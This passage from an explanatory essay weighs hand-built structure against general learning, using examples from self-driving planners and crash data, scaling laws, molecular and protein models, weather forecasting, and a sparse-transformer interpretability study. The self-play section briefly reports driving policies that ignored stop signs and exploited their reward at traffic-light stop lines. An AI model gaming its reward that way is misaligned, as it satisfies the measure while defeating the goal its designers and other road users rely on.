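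Other designs keep the modules but train them together. UniAD, a research model from 2023, has modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting motion and predicting which space other vehicles will occupy. Its planner is also a network, and a final step moves the trajectory away from the predicted occupied space.

UniAD produces a readable list of objects, but its planner also uses the modules' internal representations, so an engineer who reads the list doesn't see everything that influenced the plan. In a classical stack, the list is all the planner gets, so the engineer can see the planner's whole input. Jointly trained designs give up some of this visibility to avoid losing information at the interface between modules.

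### What the companies build and check

Waymo uses a design between modular and end-to-end. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned vectors, with training signals passing through the whole model. The model also outputs explicit representations of objects and road elements, which the car uses to check its plans.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argued against pure end-to-end systems because it is hard to understand how they make decisions. Waymo therefore keeps an independent layer in the car that monitors every trajectory the main system proposes, and calls this choice "non-negotiable". The layer is itself "AI-based", so the hand-engineered part is mainly the decision to have a separate checker. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, gave a similar reason in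 Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo also has a commercial interest in this view, since a shortcut to self-driving would help newer rivals catch up.

Tesla uses one end-to-end network and relies on cameras. It has published little about which hand-written checks, if any, can override the network. Wayve, a London company, also trains a single model for the whole driving task and argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions.

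Nvidia supplies chips and driving software to carmakers. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a system for Mercedes-Benz in which an end-to-end model runs alongside a classical stack. A separate evaluator switches control to the classical stack when its confidence in the model is low. Nvidia has also released a driving model, Alpamayo 1, for anyone to download, but not its 80,000 hours of training data. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a much simpler camera-only model with 68 million parameters, trained for less than a day on eight chips, beat Alpamayo 1 and its successor in one simulator. All three models are end-to-end, so the comparison bears on scale and training methods rather than on modular design.

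Mobileye, an Israeli supplier, has argued most explicitly for hand-written checks. In 2017 its researchers published formulas for safe driving, including one for the minimum gap a car needs in case the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. In 2024 its leaders argued that a network trained to imitate people will learn behaviour that is common but wrong, such as rolling through stop signs. The company's design also has two perception systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, so that engineers can test each separately.

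### Crash records

Waymo has by far the largest published driverless record of these companies. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas with commercial Waymo service on 1 September. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) reports more than half a million rides a week and over 270 million driverless miles through June. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

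Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are limited as evidence. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which means that earlier versions drove much of the mileage. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so part of the advantage in injury crashes may not come from better driving.

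Raw crash counts are even less informative. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell (Enrico, 2026, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*).

Waymo's cars have also had failures that don't appear in its injury figures. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Waymo had already paused these rides in May after similar incidents, and the state regulator said the corrective actions had not stopped cars from entering construction zones.

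Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, based on reports to the US road-safety regulator. One crash put someone in hospital. A single such crash in 2 million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 360,000 miles to one in 79 million. This is too little evidence to rank Tesla's driverless cars against Waymo's or against human drivers.

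Headlines about Tesla often mix different kinds of driving. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened in driverless service, at about 8 kilometres per hour or less. The two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes in July, four of them fatal, but these involved driver assistance in customers' cars, where a person is supposed to supervise.

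Outsiders often can't tell what went wrong in these cars. Two fatal crashes involved Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted the reasons from its crash reports and that the file behind its Dutch approval is also sealed.

### More than architecture differs

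Even with equally good data on both companies, a difference in performance between Waymo and Tesla would not measure the effect of architecture, because the companies also differ in sensors and maps. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, and says that cameras alone are not enough. If a camera-only car hits something in the dark that lidar would have detected, a different division into modules might not have prevented the crash. Waymo also uses detailed maps of the places it serves, while Tesla has mostly avoided such maps.

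Waymo's remote staff can assist a car that runs into trouble, while Tesla's can take over the steering and pedals. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had already stopped or could not proceed by itself. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox describes a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. A record of driverless miles therefore reflects the work of remote staff as well as the software.

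The companies also choose where and when to operate. A service that excludes freeways, snow or a difficult district avoids the crashes it would have had there. To isolate the effect of architecture, a company would have to run two systems on the same routes in identical cars, with the same sensors, maps and remote staff. Simulators make such comparisons much easier, but only for some stages of the stack.

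### A simple planner wins on nuPlan

nuPlan is a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In a closed-loop test, the planner's choices move the car, so small errors can accumulate. In an open-loop test, software only compares the planner's output with what the human driver did. Closed-loop scores run from 0 to 100, and causing a collision usually reduces the score for that scene to zero.

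Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested learned planners against the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following traffic from 2000. It sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²],

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it needs for safety. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, and δ sets how sharply the car eases off near its target speed. On an empty road the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. As the gap shrinks towards s\*, the last term grows and the car brakes.

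This rule scored 77 when other cars reacted and 76 when they replayed their recorded movements. The best learned planner, PlanCNN, scored 72 and 73. Dauner and colleagues then built PDM-Closed, which applies the rule at five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates these 15 trajectories, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant velocity, and picks the one with the best mix of safety, progress and comfort. If that trajectory leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes. PDM-Closed scored 92 with reacting cars and 93 with replayed ones.

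A version of the planner with a learned component won the 2023 nuPlan competition. But the learned component corrected only positions more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller didn't use, so it didn't affect the driving. When it corrected the whole trajectory, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

The conditions favoured rules. All planners received the true positions of objects and a detailed map, and PDM-Closed, which could not change lanes, chose trajectories with a formula much like the benchmark's own. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on the benchmark, warns that the reacting cars follow a driver model similar to PDM-Closed's, which may favour planners based on it. That similarity can't explain the whole gap, since PDM-Closed won by the same 20 points when the other cars replayed recordings.

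The result was a serious problem for planners trained by imitation. One learned planner scored 86 in the open-loop test but 54 in the closed-loop test, while PDM-Closed scored 42 and 92. How well a planner predicts what a person did is a poor guide to whether it will keep a car on the road once the car has drifted slightly off course. The same caution applies to *PlanWAM* (2026), whose end-to-end model scored 0.6 points above the human baseline on another open-loop benchmark.

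### Learned planners catch up

Later learned planners closed the gap on nuPlan by training in simulation instead of imitating human drivers. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argued in *CaRL* that rule-based planners don't scale to rare situations, and used reinforcement learning with a simple reward. Gigaflow (2025) learned through self-play, with many copies of the policy driving on the same simulated roads. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch in a similar way. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) instead combined PDM-Closed with a learned planner.

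The scores below are for traffic that reacts. InterPlan is a harder test with construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers.

| Planner | Type | nuPlan | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCNN | learned by imitation | 72 | – |
| PDM-Closed (2023) | rules | 92 | 42 |
| CaRL (2025) | reinforcement learning | 90.6 | – |
| Gigaflow (2025) | self-play | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic (April 2026) | hybrid | 94.18 | 54.1 |
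| TerraZero (July 2026) | self-play | 94.19 | 70.9 |

The hybrid planner and the fully learned planner tie on the standard test, but the learned one scores much higher on the unusual scenes. A rule-based planner tuned for those scenes scored 63.7 on them, but its score on the standard test fell slightly. Rule-based planners therefore kept their lead over learned planners for about two years.

In TerraZero, "fully learned" describes only the planner. It still received objects and roads in a structured form, without the errors of real perception, so its success shows that learning can replace a hand-written planner but not that one network should replace the whole stack. People also wrote the penalties for breaking traffic rules and the program that filled the training roads with cones, wrecks and jaywalkers, so much of the human knowledge had moved from the planner into the training environment.

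Self-play has its own failures. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies intended for real traffic on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too much on other drivers to cooperate.

Hand-written checks still help learned planners. Mosaic discards any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds, and brakes hard if neither planner offers a safe one. This check reduced the number of collisions the combined system caused in 1,118 scenes from 40 to 16. Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of those 16 to faults in the benchmark. Emergency braking was necessary in only 0.12% of time steps.

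*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that adding such a layer cut one learned planner's collisions from 117 to 97 over 220 routes, while the car also completed more of each route. The layer's design can also trade usefulness for safety. When the researchers removed its preference for making progress, collisions on 36 of the routes fell from 10 to 2, but the car finished 15 routes instead of 22.

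### Changing only the planner

All the nuPlan planners received perfect perception. Look (2026) removed that advantage in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* by keeping UniAD's learned perception fixed and replacing only its planner. He built 16 planners from textbook methods. Each received the objects UniAD detected, its forecasts and its road areas, but no detailed map, and returned six positions at half-second intervals, as UniAD's planner does.

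In a simulator with realistic camera images, nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's own, although Look had not tuned any of them for that simulator. The best, a textbook planner, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. It searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles and then optimises the car's movement along it. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car in the way, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the textbook planner in 13. When other cars steered at it, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's, because it relied on forecasts that didn't include the turn.

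This comparison isolates the planner better than comparing companies can. It also shows a practical use for a readable interface. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look could attribute those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and he couldn't tell which stage had caused the crashes.

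The evidence that textbook planning is better in general is weaker. UniAD is three years old, and WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, above every textbook planner. The simulator also doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which makes passing a stationary car easier.

### Stage by stage, or structure for rare failures

On one reading, driving repeats the history of speech recognition, with learned components replacing hand-engineered ones one stage at a time. Perception changed first, then prediction, and planners have followed since Tesla's switch and the self-play results. Even Waymo's safety layer fits this reading, since it is also AI-based. George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, draws on Sutton to argue that a driving program's code should never mention traffic cones, because people learn about cones from experience. He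 would still hand-code a system for driving trains, because that system would be simple enough to write and test.

On the other reading, structure has lasted in the system with the strongest published safety record because rare failures matter most. If dangerous failures happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn).

To be 95% confident that its cars' true failure rate is below r per mile, a company needs about 3/r miles without a failure. In the United States, roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so the company would need about 300 million miles without a death just to show that its cars are no worse. Each major software change weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

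Developers therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for crashes, and separate parts can provide some. If two perception systems each miss a dangerous object once in 10,000 hours, and their misses are independent, both will miss in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Engineers can measure each system's miss rate much more easily than the combined rate. But fog or an unfamiliar object may cause both systems to fail at once, and then the calculation greatly underestimates the risk. A checker trained on the same data as the driving system may also fail in the same situations as that system.

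Construction zones are a good test of both readings because they are uncommon and change constantly. *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructed real work zones from dashcam videos and tested planners trained on ordinary driving. A rule-based planner beat the purely learned ones by 20 to 35 points when other traffic didn't react, and a hybrid did best. The study didn't test TerraZero, which had trained with cones, so the result may reflect a lack of relevant training rather than a limit of learning. But someone had to think of adding cones to TerraZero's training, just as someone had to notice that the coin in CoinRun was always in the same place.

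Waymo's freeway incidents show that structure and a separate safety layer don't guarantee good behaviour in such places either. California will lift its restrictions only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. An explicit list of objects lets engineers demonstrate detection, but they still have to show that the planner responds correctly.

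## Whether the advantage of built-in structure shrinks with scale

A structured system that leads today may fall behind in three years or stay ahead for good. To find out which, researchers train systems with different amounts of computation and fit a scaling law, meaning a formula for how error falls as computation, data or model size grows. The usual form is

L(C) = e + a × C^(−b).

L(C) is the error of a system trained with computation C. The floor e is the error that would remain however much computation the developers used. The other term is the error that computation can remove. Its size depends on a, and b determines how fast it shrinks as computation grows. If b is 0.25, for example, sixteen times as much computation halves this term.

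A built-in assumption lowers a if it is useful, because the system has less to learn, but raises e if it is false, because training cannot remove it. For example, Walton points out in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) that convolution's assumption about neighbouring pixels often fails in a QR code.

Suppose that a structured method has an error of 0.30 + C^(−0.25), and a general method 0.10 + 2C^(−0.25). These numbers are invented, but they show how a lead can disappear:

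| Computation | Structured method | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 625 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The general method catches up with the structured method at 625 units of computation. If computation grows fourfold a year, the structured method's lead at 16 units lasts about 2.6 years.

When b is the same for both methods, the crossover point is

(difference in a ÷ difference in e)^(1/b),

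which here is (1 ÷ 0.2)⁴. If the structured method's floor were 0.20 instead of 0.30, the crossover would move from 625 to 10,000 and the lead would last 4.6 years. The timing is therefore very sensitive to how wrong the built-in assumption is, which is one reason that Sutton's "in the long run" is so hard to turn into a date.

If the assumption is exactly true, both floors are 0.10 and the curves never cross. The structured method then always reaches the same error with one sixteenth of the general method's computation. Nielsen quotes a similar view from Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more in fields where people's knowledge is weak or hard to put into mathematics.

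A structured network also often needs more computation per example. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for particle physicists, recommends comparing networks at the same total computation, with each kind using its own best model size and amount of data. Structure is worth having at scale only if it reduces error more than a network that needs less computation per example would by training on more data.

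### Small tests can pick the wrong winner

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of language model, with about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The plain transformer improved most reliably with size, although other designs beat it at some sizes.

One alternative to the transformer replaced attention with a lightweight form of convolution. At the smallest size, it predicted text almost as well as the transformer. Its error was 2.50 on a logarithmic scale, compared with the transformer's 2.47. At the largest size, the errors were 1.75 and 1.49. Another design, ALBERT, saves memory by using the same parameters in every layer. Its score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 77 to 27 as it grew. A design that computed the final word probabilities more flexibly stayed slightly ahead of the transformer at the largest size, but it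 used about 75% more computation per pass.

These results are a good reason to distrust comparisons made only at small scale. They are weaker evidence against building in human knowledge, because few of the ten designs contained any knowledge of language. Several were designed to save memory or computation, and an automated search produced one. Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so some designs may not have had their best balance of model size and training length.

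### Structure that is exactly true

Physics offers better tests, because some of its assumptions are known to hold. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms by the same amount. Designers can build a network so that rotating the input always rotates the predicted forces to match, a property called equivariance. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) contrasts Sutton's lesson with the reply that such symmetries are "not heuristics but truths about the world".

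In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the motion of rigid objects that fall and collide. One kind had rotations, reflections and shifts in position built in, and the other had to learn them. With budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the symmetric transformer consistently had about half the error. The fitted curves were

plain: 1.03 × C^(−0.268)

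symmetric: 0.14 × C^(−0.236).

The exponents are close enough that the difference could be noise, so this looks like the case in which the curves never cross. At its rate of improvement, the plain transformer would need about 13 times more computation to halve its error and catch up. Taken literally, the two formulas cross at around 10²⁷ operations, but that is a hundred million times more than the largest experiment used, which is too far to extrapolate reliably.

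Two other findings make the symmetric transformer's advantage look smaller. When data were scarce, the plain transformer could match it by training for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples. The compute budgets were measured in theoretical operations, and models with the same count differed by up to a factor of ten in training time. The symmetric transformer used the hardware less efficiently, which could cancel much of a 13-fold saving until someone writes better software for it.

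Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, got a result that is even less favourable to the bitter lesson. They trained four kinds of network to predict molecular energies and forces, and found that networks with richer built-in symmetry had larger exponents. The last column below follows from their fits:

| Network | How it represents geometry | b | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
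|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | positions, with no rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 130 times |
| EGNN | symmetric, using vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | symmetric, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | symmetric, using more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 6 times |

If these rates continued, the advantage of structure would grow with scale. The ranking was the same when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations, so slow hardware doesn't explain the ranking. They also tried penalising the plain network for breaking the symmetry. This multiplied the computation needed for training by six without improving the compute exponent.

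But every model in the study had to fit on a single 40-gigabyte chip, and the plain competitor may have been weak. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out ordinary transformers because they were unstable on this task. The plain network they used instead got worse when they added layers, while the symmetric ones kept improving. In vision, the transformer's apparent advantage in computation disappeared once researchers compared it with a better convolutional network. The symmetric networks' advantage could likewise disappear against a better plain network.

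Both studies also worked with floors of about zero. That is reasonable for an exact symmetry, which shouldn't add any error of its own. But the network's other design choices could cause a small floor that would be undetectable at these scales.

### Transformers that learn the symmetry

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, did get an ordinary transformer to work on molecules. They used the same collection of molecular data as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh and also compared their transformer with the symmetric model eSEN. They first trained the transformer to predict rounded values one at a time, much as a language model predicts words, and then trained it on the exact energies and forces.

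With equal training computation, a transformer with 1 billion parameters was about as accurate as an eSEN with 6 million. It also trained and ran faster, because chips and software are already optimised for transformers. The transformer had learned the rotation symmetry almost perfectly. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it, and their directions had an average similarity above 0.99 out of 1. In its early layers, the transformer had also learned to attend less to atoms beyond around 6 to 12 ångströms, close to the cut-offs that designers usually set by hand.

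This shows that a general network can learn the structure, but not that it will overtake eSEN, because Kreiman and colleagues compared the two at only one budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured how fast networks improve, but they didn't test a good transformer. Training Kreiman's transformer and eSEN on the same data, at budgets spanning several orders of magnitude, would largely settle the disagreement.

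Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, explain why researchers drop some symmetries and keep others. They estimate how many transformed copies of an example a network would have to see in order to learn each one:

- **Rotations:** about 20,000, which is feasible with a large dataset.
- **Reordering the atoms:** 30 × 29 × 28 × … × 1 for an atom with 30 neighbours, or more than 10³².
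- **Shifts in position:** infinitely many, for a molecule in open space.

Their network, PET, therefore learns rotations but has the other two symmetries built in. Kreiman and colleagues found that a transformer could learn to nearly ignore the order of atoms, but they still recommend building in this symmetry because it is easy. PET needed more passes through the data than symmetric networks, though each pass took less compute. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN scored 0.925. PET was clearly better at predicting vibrations, with an error of 0.119 against eSEN's 0.170.

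Sutton's essay leaves open which assumptions are safe to build in, and this calculation suggests an answer. An assumption is a good candidate if it is exactly true, takes few resources to enforce and would take a great many to learn. Rotation symmetry is exactly true, but it takes many resources to enforce and fairly few to learn, so it is the one researchers argue about.

Later work suggests that rotation symmetry becomes easier to learn at scale. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) reports that larger versions of PET, an unconstrained network, were both more accurate and more nearly symmetric. At the same numerical precision, PET could also fit two to fourteen times as many atoms on a chip as symmetric networks could. But the training method matters. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), a transformer trained to make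 its internal representations symmetric kept improving with more data, while larger versions of one that relied only on rotated training examples did worse than smaller ones. The survey *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that symmetric networks often improve faster with scale, but that exact constraints can make them harder to train.

A learned symmetry is only approximate, and small deviations can change a result. Titanium atoms can form a cubic arrangement that is balanced but unstable, like a pencil standing on its point. A symmetric network predicts no net force there, so a simulation stays in that arrangement. PET's predictions were slightly asymmetric, and this tipped the simulation into a different crystal structure. Bigi and colleagues consider this mostly harmless and sometimes useful, since real materials also leave unstable states. But they advise people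 who run automated calculations to check for this effect or restore the symmetry. For their own benchmark scores, they averaged PET's predictions over many rotations, which adds back some of the structure they had left out of the network.

Built-in symmetry isn't a complete safeguard either. *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (2026) proves that a model can have tiny errors in energy and force and still predict that a material spends nearly all its time in the wrong states. Requiring the model to respect the symmetries and depend only on nearby atoms doesn't fully prevent this, because small biases at each atom can add up across a large system. Engineers who care about a simulation's long-run behaviour have to test it directly, whichever kind of network they use.

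### Whether language can stand in for structure

Another way to avoid specialised networks is to describe a problem in words and give it to a language model. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers relevant to this approach, covering nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series and proteins. Rezaee found no evidence that language models generally replace specialised models, though they were competitive in some situations, such as when only a handful of labelled examples were available.

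Several apparent successes did not depend on the language model. When researchers removed the language model from three well-known time-series forecasting systems, the forecasts were as good or better and took far less computation. In another experiment, changing only how the text described a graph changed accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee also found that researchers working separately on proteins, tables and chemistry had all started with text and later added structural components back. He concludes that structure is "relocated rather than eliminated".

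Rezaee screened the papers alone, so another reviewer might have chosen a somewhat different set. His conclusion also concerns only structure described in language, whereas Kreiman's transformer reads atomic coordinates directly. Rezaee points to TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables without a language model. It gets its assumptions mainly from training on a huge number of artificial problems rather than from a specialised architecture, so a general learner can do well without language or much hand-made structure.

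### Protein folding

People who defend built-in structure often cite DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it won CASP14, the field's blind test, by a wide margin. Its designers built in a lot of knowledge about proteins. The network stored a record for every pair of amino acids and updated each record using information about a third, since the distances among three points have to be consistent. It also gave each amino acid its own frame of reference and described side chains by their angles of rotation.

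Four years later, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented a successor with much less built-in structure. According to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology*, the part that produces the final shape "does away with almost everything" that people thought had made AlphaFold 2 successful. It starts from random atomic positions and gradually removes the noise, as image generators do with pixels. The rest of the network changed less. It kept the records for pairs and still compares related sequences from different species, though *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* describes a smaller and simpler module for this comparison.

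The designers had a practical reason to drop the frames and angles, since AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and drug molecules, and a drug molecule has no amino acids to attach a frame to. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that working directly with atomic coordinates removed the need for frames and angles. An assumption that was correct for proteins became a limitation when the task grew, so the floor e can be zero on one task and well above zero on a broader one. Even correct structure is therefore risky for a developer who expects to expand what a system does.

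*SimpleFold* (2025) also removed the pair records and three-way updates, leaving ordinary transformer blocks. Its largest version, with 3 billion parameters, was competitive on standard tests, and accuracy improved with scale. But its training data included about 9 million protein shapes predicted by earlier models that had the structure built in, and it kept one training objective specific to proteins. SimpleFold is good evidence that a plain network can represent what AlphaFold 2 learned, but weaker evidence that a plain network could have learned it without those earlier models.

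In the related field of protein design, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that general-purpose language models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so this was a hybrid system in which a general model directed specialised ones. We can't tell from the 11% hit rate which approach is ahead without comparing it with a purely specialised system given the same targets and budget.

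The laboratory tests are still important because scaling curves in biology can mislead. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier protein model, reports that larger models trained on more data improved predictably on computer benchmarks. But OpenAI warned that such benchmarks are often of limited value because it is unclear whether a better score means a more useful protein.

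### Weather forecasting

Conventional weather forecasting programs have a different kind of built-in structure. They divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. These built-in equations are very accurate, but clouds are often smaller than a grid cell, so scientists also build in approximate formulas for them. The programs improve with more computation because a faster computer can use a finer grid.

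Learned models quickly overtook these programs on most standard measures. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) introduced GraphCast, a network trained on 39 years of past weather. GraphCast beat the main forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. In February 2025 the centre began running its own learned model alongside its conventional one.

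GraphCast still depends on physics through its data. It was trained on a reconstruction of past weather that the European centre had made by combining observations with a conventional physics-based model, and each new forecast starts from a similar estimate. As with SimpleFold, a general learner overtook a structured system partly by learning from its output.

A hybrid of built-in physics and machine learning has done well by keeping only the more reliable structure. In *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* (2024), Kochkov and colleagues describe NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale air flow and learns the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes. It was competitive with purely learned models for forecasts of up to ten days and could also simulate the climate over decades, but it did not extrapolate well to climates very different from today's.

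Structure also seems to matter more in rare conditions. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and found that the European centre's conventional model still beat leading learned models, which tended to underestimate the extremes. A record lies outside the range of earlier observations, but the equations for air flow don't depend on whether a temperature has occurred before. A scaling law fitted to average error could fail to show this difference, because record-breaking days contribute little to the average.

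### When data grow more slowly than computation

More chips do not produce more decades of weather data. Even if a general method is certain to outperform one with built-in structure given enough data, it may not do so within any period that matters to a developer.

*The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about the time it takes to check an answer. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of games because a computer can determine the winner almost immediately. If a system needs a million checks and each takes an hour, running them one after another would take 114 years. Running k checks at once would reduce the time to 114/k years, so a thousand laboratories working in parallel could finish in six weeks if there were enough funding.

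They tested a structured alternative on writing programs for graphics chips, where each check takes minutes. Their method copies how human programmers work by first getting a program to run, then making it correct, and only then making it fast. It outperformed the less structured methods they compared it with. This modestly supports a claim about chemistry or medicine, where a check can take weeks. The method is also a workflow around a language model, and better models have often made such workflows unnecessary. The arithmetic is more convincing than the experiment, although accurate simulators could shorten many of the checks.

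### Algorithms and Sutton's premise

Sutton attributes the bitter lesson to the falling cost of computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance about sixfold each year.

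In the invented example, this changes how long the structured method's lead lasts. Suppose that computation grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of it worth six times more:

| Who benefits from better algorithms | Length of the structured method's lead |
|---|---|
| neither method | 2.6 years |
| both methods | 14 months |
| only the general method | 8 months |
| only the structured method | 4.4 years |

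The structured method eventually loses in every row because its error floor is higher. But how long it stays ahead now depends as much on what researchers work on as on the price of chips. They currently work mostly on general methods. An improvement to transformers can help with text, images and molecules at once, while an improvement to eSEN mainly helps people who study atoms. Kreiman's transformer ran faster than a network with less than a hundredth as many parameters, largely because many engineers had already worked on making transformers fast.

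Kaplan's claim doesn't refute Sutton, since most of the recent gains have gone into the general learning methods Sutton recommends. Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover which algorithms work.

However, it does weaken the argument that human ideas will lose out as computation gets cheaper. Nielsen gives the example of factoring large numbers, where algorithms based on human understanding have brought much more progress than faster chips. If ideas now account for most of the progress in AI too, general methods may owe part of their success to the number of people improving them, and a structured method could be behind because few people work on it. The fits by Brehmer, Ngo and their colleagues can't separate this effect from the merits of the designs themselves, because each fit records how a design performed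 with the training methods available at the time.

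## What designs built for safety have cost so far

Most of the structure discussed so far was meant to improve performance. Structure that lets people read or check a system can be worth a limited loss of performance. Few teams have measured how much capability, money or time they give up by designing for safety, a loss often called the alignment tax.

### Removing most of the connections

A single neuron in an ordinary language model responds to many unrelated things, so researchers learn little from seeing that it is active. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this by training small transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights (connection strengths) in each part of the network, setting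 the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until the sparsest models had about one weight in 1,000 left.

To measure readability, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it while every other unit stayed frozen at its average activity. This part, called a circuit, had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about

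e^(−0.15) ≈ 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention unit copies the type to the end of the string. A different circuit tracks nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Soares had suggested predicting strange failures as a test of whether a team understands its system, and this team passed on a very small scale. But each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had picked tasks that looked simple.

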